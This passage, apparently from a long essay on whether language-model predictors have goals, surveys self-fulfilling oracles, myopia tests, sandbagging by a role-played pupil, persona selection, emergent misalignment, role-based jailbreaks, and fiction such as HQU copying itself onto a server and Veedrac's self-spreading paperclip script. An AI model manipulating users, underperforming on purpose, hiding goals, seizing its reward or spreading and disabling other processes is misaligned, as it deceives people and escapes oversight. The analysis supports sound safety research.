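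Another predictor tried 101 possible announcements and kept the one with the smallest error. It chose a value with zero error, which Armstrong had included to represent hacking the system or tricking its users. The averaging predictor never searched for such a value, as the fixed-text argument would suggest, but its forecasts were very poor.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) expected that most oracles would be motivated to manipulate people through their answers. Their oracle was an agent whose only possible actions were answers, so they assumed it had goals, which the no-goals reply denies of predictors. Paul Christiano later asked whether a simple sequence predictor could replace the goal-directed oracle in Armstrong's design for preventing manipulation. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) answered that it could.

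In this design, the system sometimes erases a forecast before anyone reads it. The predictor learns to forecast what will happen when its forecast is erased, and it gives that answer every time. For the bank, it would report the chance of a run if savers saw no forecast. The forecast describes only cases in which nobody reads it, so it cannot make itself true. The drawback is that users are usually not in the situation it describes.

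Keeping a predictor from forming a model of itself would be a weaker safeguard. Suppose it learns from its data that some AI system's forecasts usually come true. It may then predict events by working out what that system would forecast and giving the same answer. If that system is the predictor itself, it will make self-fulfilling forecasts without having identified itself as the system.

### Myopia and the loss on later tokens

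Alignment researchers call a system myopic if it optimizes only its current answer and ignores later consequences. According to the separate-scores argument, next-token training produces myopic models because it scores each token separately.

Training can lead a transformer to give up some accuracy on the next token for more accuracy later, for example by preparing a rhyme several words before it is needed. Suppose a network can store only one of two pieces of information at a line break. The first would lower the loss on the next token by 0.1 bits, and the second, a useful rhyme, would lower the loss eight tokens later by 0.5 bits. Training favours storing the rhyme, even though this makes the next prediction 0.1 bits worse.

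But training still does not reward the network for steering. The next eight words of the training text are the same whatever it predicts, so giving extra probability to a line that would be easier to finish does not improve its score. A forum participant pointed out that during training, a model's internal activations affect its loss on later tokens, while its output affects only the score for the current one. (For the same reason, training does not directly teach a model to avoid getting stuck in loops when it writes.) The conclusion that steering goes unrewarded depends on the text being fixed and would not follow just from scoring each token separately.

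### The steering test of 2022

In late 2022, Murphy and Kinniment tried to test language models for non-myopia. They defined a myopic model as one that chooses the next token using only what it has learned for minimizing the loss on that token. A non-myopic model can accept a higher loss on the next token to get a lower total loss over several tokens. They expected non-myopia mainly in models further trained on human feedback, which rates whole answers, and not in base models.

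In a simplified version of their prompt, the researchers asked the model to choose at random between two answers. Answer A was an abusive message full of conspiracy theories, and answer B was "Hi, I am here to help". They recorded only the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. Because the letters themselves are harmless, the researchers reasoned that a model which avoided "A" must be anticipating the abuse that would follow.

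Murphy and Kinniment ran 1,088 such prompts, varying the order of the answers, on four sizes of GPT-3 and on the corresponding InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. On average, the base models hardly favoured either letter. Three of the four InstructGPT models clearly favoured the letter of the harmless answer. On 1,122 control prompts, in which both answers were harmless or both were offensive, all four InstructGPT models showed little preference for either letter. The prompts came from only about 32 sets of answers and 25 templates, so Murphy and Kinniment warned that their error bars were probably too narrow.

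They also realized that a myopic model could produce the same result. The letter "A" appears next to abuse in the prompt, and a model might learn to avoid any token near such text without anticipating what comes after it. Most of the models also hadn't gone through the reinforcement learning that the researchers originally had in mind. OpenAI had recently explained that these models learned by imitating human-written answers and the model answers with the highest human rating.

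The test was weak evidence about base models for another reason. A predictor that steered to lower its loss would favour predictable text, and abusive text is not necessarily less predictable than a friendly greeting. The researchers recognized that base models needed a different test, and suggested one in their example with "~!@".

When they published, they had begun a follow-up experiment comparing prompts for which the letter alone was a sufficient answer with prompts that implied the model would go on to repeat the whole message. They would count it as non-myopia if a model avoided the offensive answer more strongly with the second kind of prompt.

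### What the word was supposed to mean

People discussing the test meant different things by myopia. Gwern argued that GPT-3 could not be myopic because it looked ahead to choose between "a" and "an". When a prompt described an orange predator from India, GPT-3 favored "a", as in "a tiger". For a clever orange ape from Indonesia, it was split about 55 to 45 between "a" and "an", but it wrote "orangutan" after either article. Gwern suggested that people's uncertainty about which article to use might explain the split.

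The researchers answered that a model that expects "orangutan" is still myopic by their definition, because that expectation helps it predict "an". A non-myopic model would accept a worse prediction of the article to do better on the noun. Gwern was right that such a model computes information about later words, as Hanna and Ameisen's experiments with Qwen models later confirmed. The safety argument, however, was about whether a model sacrifices accuracy to influence later text, and choosing the right article isn't evidence that it does.

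Another commenter objected to the follow-up experiment by describing three models. The first has a prompt describing a conversation in which the AI never says anything offensive, the second has learned to imitate the first without the prompt, and the third was trained with reinforcement learning that penalizes offensive conversations. The commenter argued that all three should avoid a letter that leads to an offensive message, so either all of them should count as myopic or none should. Murphy replied that avoidance was better evidence of non-myopia if the model had been trained on whole answers and had no instruction to be inoffensive, but he admitted that examining the model's internals would be a better test. The objection is convincing because the proposed difference lies in how the models were trained, which their answers do not reveal.

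Others doubted that myopia over a few words mattered much. One critic pointed out that running beam search on a model's outputs would remove most of its short-sightedness within a sentence but hardly make it more dangerous. Another would reserve the term "non-myopic" for models that accept a worse result now to gain something in a later conversation. That behavior is closer to the lasting objective that deceptive alignment requires, and the 2022 test did not measure it.

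### Goals that belong to characters

In 2021, Demski suggested that GPT-3 might be hiding some of its abilities. A commenter objected, "It's not an agent. It's a predictor," and added that GPT-3 did not want to make paperclips. Demski asked how the commenter could know it was not an agent, since the question about inner optimizers was whether a predictor acquires its own goals. The commenter accepted this as a fair point.

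*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), by Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, made the philosophical case for caution about such words. Shanahan distinguished the bare language model, which only predicts which words are likely to come next given the statistics of human text, from the larger system that contains it. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He called confusing the two "a profound category mistake". Similarly, he pointed out, a model may know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but it makes no sense to say that it knows that twinkle twinkle little.

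Shanahan's category-mistake argument concerns knowledge and belief, so it can't show that predictors have no goals without a further argument. He held that having a belief about the world requires being able to revise it in light of evidence from the world, which a bare model can't do. An inner objective may not require that ability. The imagined maze predictor that searches for routes ending at something red, for example, needs only a way to score routes described in text.

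Shanahan's description of the bare model is accurate, but it would also fit a predictor that contained a learned optimizer. He considered whether training could produce mechanisms that deserve a higher-level description. His reply, which was again about belief, was that such mechanisms could not be sensitive to the truth of the sentences they predict, because the model has no access to anything outside the text.

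He also wrote that the category mistake applied only to the bare model. He thought it made sense to ask whether a whole system has beliefs, though the answer for a simple question-answering program was still no. He discussed SayCan, a robot whose language model rates how useful possible actions would be, while a separate component judges which are feasible. He recommended caution even there, because the robot's use of language was so limited.

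Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejected the reading that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. He had meant to discuss when it is appropriate to use a word. He considered it misleading to attribute beliefs to a completely passive model, but saw less need for caution as developers add conversation, images, tools and finally a body. For example, a simple chatbot cannot look to see whether a particular pot is full of water, but a robot might be able to. This version of the reply depends on what people have built around the predictor, so it gives little reassurance about systems that can act.

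### Later defences and objections

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, a LessWrong writer defended the reply by arguing that language models had become much more capable, but nobody had found an agent inside them that used its general abilities to predict text, and they did not seem to be getting closer to having one. The methods for finding such an agent were weak, so the failure to find one was only a modest reason to doubt that one existed.

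One critic answered that human-level intelligence involves agency. As an example, the critic made up a password and gave only its SHA-256 hash, a string that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to reverse. A person asked to predict the password could try millions of possibilities on a computer or offer the critic five dollars for it. The writer replied that a language model can't do either before outputting the next token. The critic agreed and concluded that a predictor alone would never reach human level, but that a larger system that could act before answering might. They disagreed mainly about whether the predictor was the right thing to worry about.

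The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a similar position in *GPT as an Intelligence Forklift* (2023). A forklift lets a weak person lift more than a champion weightlifter can, but it has no goals of its own. Barak argued that a pretrained model could likewise supply intelligence to an agent without being one. The agent could be a person, or an AI that developers make from the same model through prompts or further training. Barak estimated that next-token prediction accounted for 99.9 percent of the computation that went into such an AI. Training on static text allows far more learning steps than acting in the world and waiting for a reward.

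Barak thought that if many agents can use the same forklift, a future with many competing agents is more likely than one dominated by a single agent, though he did not claim it would be safer. One commenter granted that training a network to predict mostly produces intelligence without agency, but thought that unlimited training of this kind would eventually produce agency too, and that turning a predictor into an agent was already easy. The share of computation that Barak cited is also a poor measure of risk, because a small amount of further training can determine what a very capable model does with its abilities.

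Some recent versions of the reply are more sweeping. *AI and World Models* (2026) asserts that a language model contains "no beliefs, feelings, consciousness or intelligence" and that people think otherwise because they instinctively see a mind in anything that can hold a conversation. That instinct would explain why people misjudge chatbots, but it isn't evidence of what a network computes. Experiments on internal states are more informative. Holmov and colleagues, for example, found that a chat model's inference about a user's intent can affect whether it refuses a request. The inference can have this effect even if no one calls it a belief.

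## Simulated characters as agents

The goals in a text can affect the world even if they belong to its characters and not to the model. Suppose a company has a base model write the emails of a fictional debt collector, Marta, who wants customers to pay within a week. Ordinary software sends each email and adds the customer's reply to the text. If the model predicts Marta well, it will tend to write a firmer email after an excuse and a friendlier one after a promise to pay. If someone edits the prompt so that Marta secretly wants customers to dispute their debts, the emails will change, and so will the customers' behaviour. In both cases the emails push customers towards what Marta wants, although the model gains nothing from it.

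The model, the text and the mail software together come close to being an agent, and the only goal involved is Marta's. The model doesn't have to work out what effect each letter will have. It could handle routine excuses well by learning which letters usually follow them, but it would then do badly when a customer tried something new.

### What a dangerous character would need

For the argument to apply to serious harm, the character has to be competent. Stories about AI takeovers usually don't explain how the difficult steps are done. One forum participant pointed out that they tend to include a step such as building nanobots that take over the world, and that a dangerous model would have to supply instructions that worked. A model able to do that could probably think of betraying its users without having read about it. Longer plans are also more likely to fail. If each step has a 1 percent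 chance of ruining the plan, a 20-step plan succeeds 82 percent of the time and a 300-step plan only 5 percent.

The character also has to persist beyond the prompt that introduced it. Marta exists only in the model's input, which for GPT-3 was limited to about 2,000 tokens. Anything earlier had no effect unless later text repeated it. One commenter worried about "viruses", text patterns that lead a model to repeat them and so never drop out of its input. A character could also persist through training data, if people published its story on web pages used to train a later model.

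The character also has to know its real situation. A model continuing the lines of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, will try to control a spaceship that does not exist. Another commenter thought it would be more dangerous for a future GPT-6 to play an evil GPT-6, because that character's plans could take account of the model's actual strengths and limits. The same commenter reported that GPT-3 sometimes inferred that it was GPT-2 when its text began to loop. But *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports more systematic tests in which base models could not recognize when they were generating the text themselves, though models with further training could. A prompt can still tell the character what it is.

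Finally, the text needs a channel to the world, such as a reader who follows its advice or software that carries out its commands.

### Early worries about role-play

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern lists several dangers of tool AIs, including that a tool's internal planner might discover instrumental drives and act on them. These drives are aims, such as gaining resources, that help with almost any goal. He adds that this danger had seemed "mostly theoretical" until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only from existing text. The remark is undated, but it mentions Decision Transformer, which dates from 2021, so he must have written or revised it that year or later.

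GPT-3's role-play showed that prediction can teach a model how goal-directed people behave. This supports a different worry from the one on Gwern's list. The role-play did not show that GPT-3 had an internal planner, or that such a planner had discovered any drives.

Commenters were already raising the worry about characters in July 2020, in a LessWrong discussion about asking GPT-N for alignment research. One suggested that problems could begin if GPT-N started working out what an unfriendly AI would do. Another gave an example in which GPT-N recommends checking models for ten types of nefarious activity and, in describing them, writes something nefarious. Safety research tends to involve this kind of text because a good researcher has to imagine how a hostile system would think. A person can do this and then return to their own aims, but a base model has only the text to indicate whether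 the next lines should come from the researcher or the imagined system.

### Whether GPT-3 played dumb

In the same month, people were arguing about a transcript from AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. A user, Arthur Breitman, had tried to get a character called John to learn about balanced parentheses. The string "(())" is balanced because each opening bracket has a matching closing bracket after it, while ")(" is not. John often answered incorrectly. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that GPT-3 might not have grasped the idea, or it might have predicted that John would fail to grasp it.

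Yudkowsky offered OpenAI $1,000 if it could show definitively whether GPT-3 had "deliberately" done worse than it could in that session. He expected the money to go unclaimed, and was most alarmed that nobody could tell whether it had. The Alignment Forum's *Bounties & Prizes (active)* page still listed the offer five years later.

Some of the disagreement was about the word "deliberately". One commenter argued that deliberate pretence would mean predicting a less likely text to serve some other goal, whereas in Yudkowsky's scenario a wrong answer is the most likely continuation for a slow pupil. Another commenter compared this with asking a system for a cartoon and getting a cartoon instead of a photograph. Others wanted to know whether GPT-3 had computed the right answer and then given John a wrong one, or had never computed it.

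John's score could not settle this. By one commenter's count, he got 18 of 32 questions right, and someone guessing at random would do at least that well about 30 percent of the time. A model that knew every answer and added random mistakes to portray a confused pupil could get the same score. A score far below chance would be more informative, because a character can be wrong nearly every time only if something in the model tracks the right answers. Random guessing would get six or fewer of 32 right only about once in 3,700 attempts. One participant proposed prompting GPT-3 to aim for such a score.

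Other details made the role-play explanation less likely. GPT-3 also wrote mistakes for the teacher, which Breitman edited out. John missed a question whose answer he had already heard, even though the narration had said he had learned all the rules. Another user tried the task with mathematicians, a futuristic calculator and a simulated Python interpreter, and they also performed poorly. If GPT-3 had made mistakes only because it was portraying John, the calculator should have succeeded. But another person used a different prompt and got correct answers for all four short strings they tried. The simplest explanation is that GPT-3 had a weak ability that depended heavily on the prompt.

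A commenter suggested a better test that would introduce the same speaker as clever in one prompt and slow in another, then compare the probability the model assigns to the correct answer as the problems get harder. The Professor Smith experiment, which Andreas later cited, tested truthfulness in a similar way, but it could not show whether the model had computed the right answer when it gave a wrong one.

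### Clippy and the mixture of characters

Gwern's 2022 short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* imagines how role-play could lead to disaster. Its AI, HQU, reads an old web page about Clippy, an AI that behaves well until it can safely turn to making paperclips. While predicting Clippy's words, HQU notices that Clippy's history matches its own. It assigns a 0.001 percent probability to being Clippy, then imagines Clippy seizing the computers that calculate its reward and setting the reward much higher.

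HQU's choices begin to shift towards Clippy's. It treats this as evidence that it is Clippy, and its estimate of the probability rises to 0.1 percent. Eventually it breaks into a badly programmed website and copies itself onto the site's server.

HQU comes from an evolutionary search that selects programs for the rewards they earn in simulated games, so it is not a plain text predictor. It also trains on web navigation and programming tasks, and its weights keep changing as it works. In the decisive step, HQU multiplies a small probability by an enormous reward. A one-in-100,000 chance of a reward of a billion is worth 10,000, which could outweigh the reward for any ordinary task. A base model has no reward estimate to use in this calculation and cannot retain an idea from one document to the next.

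One part of the story does apply to GPT-3. Once the sampling software has drawn a sentence that sounds like Clippy, the model is more likely to write the next one as Clippy. A random draw could introduce other characters the same way, such as someone who believes rutabagas are sentient. A forum participant described a GPT-like agent as a mixture of all the characters it had learned to play. Because the training text contains many stories about treacherous AIs, the participant guessed that the mixture already included an evil AI biding its time, with a probability of perhaps one in billions.

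A prompt that describes a reliable and trustworthy assistant would not rule out this deceptive character, because a deceptive AI would describe itself the same way. If honest and deceptive characters are equally likely to write the prompt, then by Bayes' rule it does not change the odds between them. If the deceptive character had a probability of one in a billion, it would almost never appear by chance. But about 30 bits of evidence would raise it to even odds, and one sentence announcing that the friendly AI has revealed its true nature could supply that much.

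Another participant replied that these stories only describe treachery, and that their human readers can still switch the real AI off. For a real betrayal, the model would have to go from describing a treacherous act to performing one at the right moment, which the participant thought unlikely unless the model could also have reached the idea by its own reasoning. This argument is strongest for GPT-3 and weaker for a model whose text includes commands that software runs, because the same words then both describe an action and perform it.

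Some readers also criticized the story on technical grounds. One could not think of a structure for the AI that fitted all the facts in the story, so could not tell what the sentences about its thoughts meant. Another thought HQU did not need to identify with Clippy, since a system trained on rewards might learn to seek control of its reward. Gwern agreed that the details were unnecessary and said he had wanted to give readers a vivid example.

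### The simulator and its characters

In September 2022, janus proposed separate terms for the model and its characters. A simulator is a model trained to predict how sequences continue, and a simulacrum is anything its text portrays, such as a rock or a smuggler planning a route. janus compared the simulator with the laws of physics, which govern people's behaviour without sharing their desires. One model can write both a hero and a villain in a scene, then make the villain lose because stories often end that way. According to janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis", a predictor can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to its own. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains that janus was rejecting three older categories for such models: the agent, the oracle and the genie (an AI that carries out an order and then waits for the next). janus considered the characters capable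 of planning and persuasion, and did not conclude that they were harmless.

### Limits on what a character can do

Some people doubted that a character could be competent enough to be dangerous. One LessWrong writer argued that no character would be much more intelligent than the smartest person in the training data. Even if a future GPT understood physics better than any physicist, its output would not show this, because no human author would have written the better answer. The argument follows from the training loss, which is lowest when the model's predictions match what people write. If experts solve a certain kind of problem 20 percent of the time, the best predictor will portray an expert who fails 80 percent of the time, even if the network could always find the solution.

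janus answered that a predictor can combine patterns from many sources into behaviour that none of them shows, and gave Decision Transformer as an example. This system learns from recorded attempts at a task, each labelled with its score. When a user asks for a high score, it predicts the actions that would go with one. According to janus, it matched the best methods for learning from recordings although the recorded behaviour was random. The comparison has a weakness, because text rarely comes with a score for how well each sentence served its author's purpose. A user can ask for a brilliant strategist, but the model has to infer from human examples what one would write.

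A limit near human ability would not make characters safe. Another commenter pointed out that a model with only human abilities might still work much faster than people. A company could also run many copies of a character at once, and one model's training text covers more subjects than any person has read about. So the limit is a better reason to doubt that a character could produce a single brilliant invention than to doubt that it could do large amounts of skilled work. The limit also applies only to imitation, since reinforcement learning can reward answers that no human author would have produced.

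Some people hoped to get advanced research from a model by asking for a LessWrong post from 2050, written by a researcher in a stable world where AI had not taken over. A critic objected that every author in the training data lives in our world, so the model would produce what a present-day author imagines such a researcher would write. All the documents dated 2050 in the training text are fiction, jokes or mistakes. Even if fiction is rare on LessWrong, a post with that date is far more likely to be fiction than anything else.

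The proposal's defender thought that enough context could make the model treat the prompt as a real research post. The critic agreed that the model could be convinced of the post's date, because a model trained on posts from many years might extrapolate how they change. But the critic argued that the training data all come from one world, so the model cannot learn how writing differs between worlds where AI will take over and worlds where it won't. The critic mentioned one exception, a prompt containing a program that simulates researchers in a safe world, but nobody could write that program without first solving the problem some other way.

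The fact that a model is writing fiction is a good reason not to treat its text as a forecast. It offers much less protection against dangerous characters, because a fictional villain's command to delete files will delete real files if software carries it out. One forum participant thought a model's story about taking over the world could in principle lead to a real takeover. Most stories are not realistic plans, but one could be. Whether it would work depends on how hard the world is to take over and how capable the model is, not on whether the author meant the text as fiction.

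### What a character says it wants

A character can also state a goal without doing anything to achieve it. In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues published tests that asked language models about desires such as self-preservation. The answers show what the model predicts the character would say, but not that the model would act to keep itself running, or even that the same character would do so later in the text.

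*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a later example that makes the difference clear. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, how it differed from other AI assistants. They had already written the start of its private reasoning, which said it should not reveal its "secret goal". Claude continued the reasoning by naming the goal as making paperclips, then gave the user an ordinary answer. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's training rewarded an interest in paperclips. Fiction and essays about AI often use this goal, so it was an obvious way to complete the sentence. Similarly, another Claude model running a small vending business promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie.

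Researchers have to give a character choices to find out whether it pursues a goal. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) asked Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 27 billion weights, to choose between tasks from a set of 500. The model did this with 15 prompts that each described a different character, and with no such prompt as a baseline. The researchers used the choices to estimate how strongly each character preferred each task. Such choices are better evidence of a preference than a character's statements, but they don't show that the character will work towards a goal over many steps or give something up to reach it.

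### How a model selects its character

Chat models normally write as one character, a helpful AI assistant. Marks and colleagues argue that a base model learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines this one, which they call the Assistant. They credit the general idea to earlier writers, including Andreas and janus. On their account, each training example affects the model's estimate of what sort of character would write such a response.

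Marks and colleagues use this to explain a result from Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained a language model to answer simple coding requests with insecure code. The model then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world, although the training examples concerned only code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues suggest that the insecure code was evidence that the assistant was malicious rather than competent and ethical.

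Invented numbers can illustrate how strong such evidence could be. Suppose the Assistant starts with a 1 percent probability of being malicious, and a malicious writer is ten times as likely as a well-meaning one to add a security flaw nobody asked for. Three independent examples would multiply the odds of malice by 1,000, from 1:99 to about 10:1, which is a probability of 91 percent. If the user had asked for insecure code, a well-meaning writer would be as likely as a malicious one to provide it, so the probability would stay at 1 percent. Training uses gradient descent, which need not follow Bayes' rule this closely.

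The calculation fits results from inoculation prompting. When researchers added an explicit request for insecure code to the training prompts, the model did not become broadly misaligned, even though it was trained on the same code. Marks and colleagues also describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then gave the number of US states as 38. Someone who uses such names probably lives in the nineteenth century, and the model seems to have inferred that its character did too. These results are good evidence that training on a narrow behaviour can change a model's broader representation of who is speaking, but they do not show that every change in behaviour works this way.

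*R²A* (2026) writes the process as an equation similar to the one for a text's unknown author:

π(τ | x, p) = ∫ q(z | x, p) P(τ | x, z) dz

Here x is the task and its context, p is the requested character, z is the character the model adopts, and τ is the complete output. The function q describes how the model selects a character, and P describes how it plays that character. A model can therefore fail by choosing the wrong character or by playing the right one badly. In John's case, nobody knew whether GPT-3 had chosen a slow pupil or had tried to play a capable one and got the brackets wrong.

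The selected character may also combine parts of many people. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay constant across one speaker's documents. It raises the concern that later training builds the Assistant from fragments of many personas. The Assistant could then inherit values that its developers did not intend.

### How firmly a character holds

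janus had described GPT's characters as short-lived, since a change of scene can make them disappear. This counts against a character carrying out a long plan, but software can insert the character's description into every prompt, and some harmful acts take only a few sentences. Further training also makes one character the default. How much this helps depends on how reliably a model stays in that character.

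*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured this in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Chen and colleagues (2025) had identified persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Lu and colleagues extended the method to 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts. They asked each model 240 questions in each role, averaged its internal activity over its answers, and looked for the directions in which the roles differed most.

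In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical roles to roles such as analyst and reviewer, with the default Assistant close to the analyst and reviewer end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the Assistant and the average role. Pushing the models away from the Assistant made all three more likely to take on another identity. Gemma usually took on a nonhuman identity, Llama took on human and nonhuman identities equally often, and Qwen was the most likely to describe itself as having lived a human life. Playing an economist, Qwen gave its birthplace as São Paulo instead of naming the company that made it.

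The axis seems to come partly from next-token prediction. When Lu and colleagues pushed two base models along it towards the Assistant, the models' text increasingly described helpful human occupations, such as therapist or consultant. The association with being an AI apparently came later. This supports the claim that training selects from characters the model already has.

Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The target models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing. They drifted away during therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, although no user had asked them to take on another role. The latest user message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far it moved from its previous answer. The drift may therefore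 come less from a lasting change of character than from a model repeatedly responding to messages that call for a different one.

In one experiment, Qwen first answered a harmless question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful request. It complied more often when its first answer was further from the Assistant, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role also mattered, as a demon complied more often than an angel even though the two were about equally far from the Assistant.

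Limiting how far Qwen and Llama could move along the axis reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent on prompts that used a role to get around safety training, without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability. This is strong evidence that the character a model adopts affects its behaviour, but it also shows that models can still adopt other characters after ordinary training. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) notes that a trait that rarely appears under the default prompt may appear strongly when a user asks for it, and proposes training models not to show the trait even when asked.

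### Goals outside the character

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of agency in a chat model. On one view, the underlying model has its own goals and plays the Assistant only to further them. On another, it runs the Assistant as a simulation, much as an operating system runs a program, and has no preference about what the Assistant does. Both views can explain a friendly answer. Experiments on characters cannot easily distinguish them, because a model with hidden goals could play the Assistant using the same internal representations as a model without them.

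Other researchers think it is wrong to describe even the Assistant as a selection from a fixed set of characters. They point out that people also infer who they are from their past behaviour, but can reflect on what they infer and change. An AI with more opportunity to reflect might develop a self-model unlike any character in its training text.

Reinforcement learning could make this more important. In the LessWrong discussion of *The persona selection model*, one commenter singled out the question of whether models will remain like characters as this training grows, citing the scenario *AI 2027*, in which training for agency eventually uses more computation than next-token prediction. Such training rewards results even if no human or fictional character would have obtained them that way. Marks and colleagues say that behaviour very unlike that of any person or character in the training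 text would count against their account. If a model steered towards the same unusual result while playing characters as different as an angel and a demon, that would be one sign of a goal outside the character.

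## When a predictor's answer is a program that acts

Even a predictor playing a helpful assistant could produce an agent, because the most useful answer to a request might be a program that acts. The writer Veedrac explored this in April 2022 in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a short story with a commentary. The story describes a language model with many of the limits that made text predictors seem safe, and how a single answer could get around them.

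### A model with no wants and no memory

The model in the story has a few thousand layers, compared with GPT-3's 96, and better intuition than any human who has ever lived. Its developers trained it mainly on existing text, then adjusted a small share of its weights to make its answers plausible, informative and honest. Veedrac grants it these limits:

- It wants nothing. It answers as well as it can, and training never gave it a reason to gather resources or improve itself.
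- It has no memory and cannot plan beyond one forward pass, which Veedrac equates with about ten seconds of human thought.
- It cannot build on its own discoveries, so its ideas are never too advanced for people to check.
- It has no sense of itself as a real system and no preference for the real world over a fictional one.
- It doesn't know the date, where it is running or whom it is working for.
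- It is a pile of specialized tricks, with no general reasoning method that it could apply over and over.

One commenter disputed the limit on planning, arguing that a GPT model can write part of a plan into its text and continue from there in later passes. Veedrac replied that the model would also have to decide to do this, and that almost nothing in its training text would have encouraged the habit. The story doesn't depend on who is right, because its planning happens in software outside the model.

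### The paperclip script

The user opens a program that shows the model one line of introduction, describing a conversation with a smart, helpful, concise and truthful language model. The user then asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow. The model suggests buying them online and names two websites. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short shell script, a list of commands for a computer to carry out. The script does four things:

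1. It stores a piece of text to put in front of every question to the model. This text explains that the question is part of a script to get the most paperclips by tomorrow, and that the model can be called again.
2. It asks the model for a list of ideas.
3. For each idea, it calls the model separately and asks for code that implements it.
4. It runs that code immediately, without showing it to anyone.

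The goal comes from the user's question, but the script changes it slightly. The user wanted "lots of" paperclips, while the goal stored in the script is to make "the most", which no number of paperclips would satisfy. The goal has no effect while the script is only text on a screen. Once someone runs the script, every call to the model includes the goal, and the computer acts on the answers. Veedrac counts even this first script as an agent because it has a stated goal and a small routine for pursuing it. The routine is crude because it tries every idea on the list. Any selection happens inside the model when it generates the list.

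The model can write this without a hidden motive. It has to recognize that language models can turn short ideas into simple programs, and that the helpful assistant in the text would know this too. It treats itself as a language model only because the introduction mentions one. It also has to make up the command for calling itself, since it has no information about how the user runs it.

In the story's real ending, the user reads the script and decides not to run it, because it might send thousands of emails or place a dozen orders on Amazon. The user follows the earlier advice instead.

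### If someone ran it

Veedrac then considers what else could have happened. As written, the script would fail immediately because it calls the model with an invented command. Its last step also misspells the name under which it stored each idea, so even with a working command it would request code without specifying what the code should do. The misspelling is probably Veedrac's mistake, but a generated program has to avoid or repair such errors.

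Even if the details were right, the script might crash or place many unwanted orders. In the most serious version, one of the calls infers from its prompt that it is part of an agent whose parts should be coordinated. It suggests measuring the time left and passing this on to later calls. To do that, a new program has to write a modified version of the script that launched it, and its own calls propose further changes. The programs spread to other computers in the same cluster, using access commands they find in the user's command history.

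By this point, many programs are duplicating one another's work. Then one branch starts recording its results in a database, detects that it is better organized than the others, and shuts them down after saving copies of their code. The model's weights stay the same throughout, and Veedrac describes the system as evolving around the model rather than inside it.

A moderate improvement in the reliability of the model's code could turn a script that dies out into one that spreads. Suppose each program asks the model for five ideas. If one in ten of the resulting programs works and calls the model again, each program has 0.5 working successors on average, and the process soon dies out. If three in ten work, the average is 1.5, and after ten rounds there would be about 58 programs for each one at the start.

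Veedrac also argues that only one branch has to survive. If 500 programs each had an independent 1 percent chance of finding a good way to coordinate, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. But the same model wrote all these programs from similar prompts, and in the story many are near copies of one another. They would tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance could be much lower.

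Commenters questioned two steps in this version. One asked how a program could shut down its siblings when it seemed to have access only to the results of programs it had started. Veedrac answered that they all ran on an ordinary computer with the same permissions, so any of them could use the standard command for stopping another. The commenter accepted this. An engineer could easily block this step by giving each program only the permissions it needs.

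Another commenter didn't see why a model without a conception of itself would think about its role in an agent. Veedrac replied that the prompt could supply the facts, for example by stating that the call belongs to a tree of calls whose goal is to make paperclips. The model would not have to believe this. To continue the prompt competently, it would have to work out what the described system would do next, and a competent system would coordinate its parts. The same argument implies that a simulated character could be dangerous, except that here the character is a piece of software and the description of it is true.

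### Why good answers might include agents

By "optimality" Veedrac means roughly how close something comes to the best possible answer. A nuclear weapon has a lot of it without being an agent, while a dog is an agent but not a dangerous one. The general claim is that a system which is very good at hard, open-ended requests will often answer with agents, because agents work. The claim needs four premises:

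1. The model's answers are good at getting the user what they asked for, beyond being plausible as text.
2. Agents are among the best answers to hard requests.
3. The model can write a working agent despite its limits.
4. Someone, or some piece of software, carries out the answer.

The second premise is convincing. One commenter explained that an agent can reach its target in a wide range of circumstances, including ones nobody described to it in advance. This is more valuable because the model cannot know which shops are open or how the user pays, while a program can look these things up. The third premise is also plausible, since the script is only a few lines long and leaves all the difficult thinking to later calls.

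For a pure text predictor, the first premise is the weakest, because such a model imitates what people write, and most people asked for a better way to get paperclips would have suggested asking a colleague. Veedrac writes that training gave the model "a small sliver of general optimality", but concedes that nothing trained it to give answers so much better than those in its training text. According to the story, it is pure coincidence that a self-improving agent is such a good answer. This rules out a motive on the model's part, but doesn't explain why a predictor would find that answer. The fine-tuning for informative answers might explain it, or the introduction might have led the model to portray someone clever enough to think of the script. One commenter suggested that a future model might write such a script because its training text included a story like this one.

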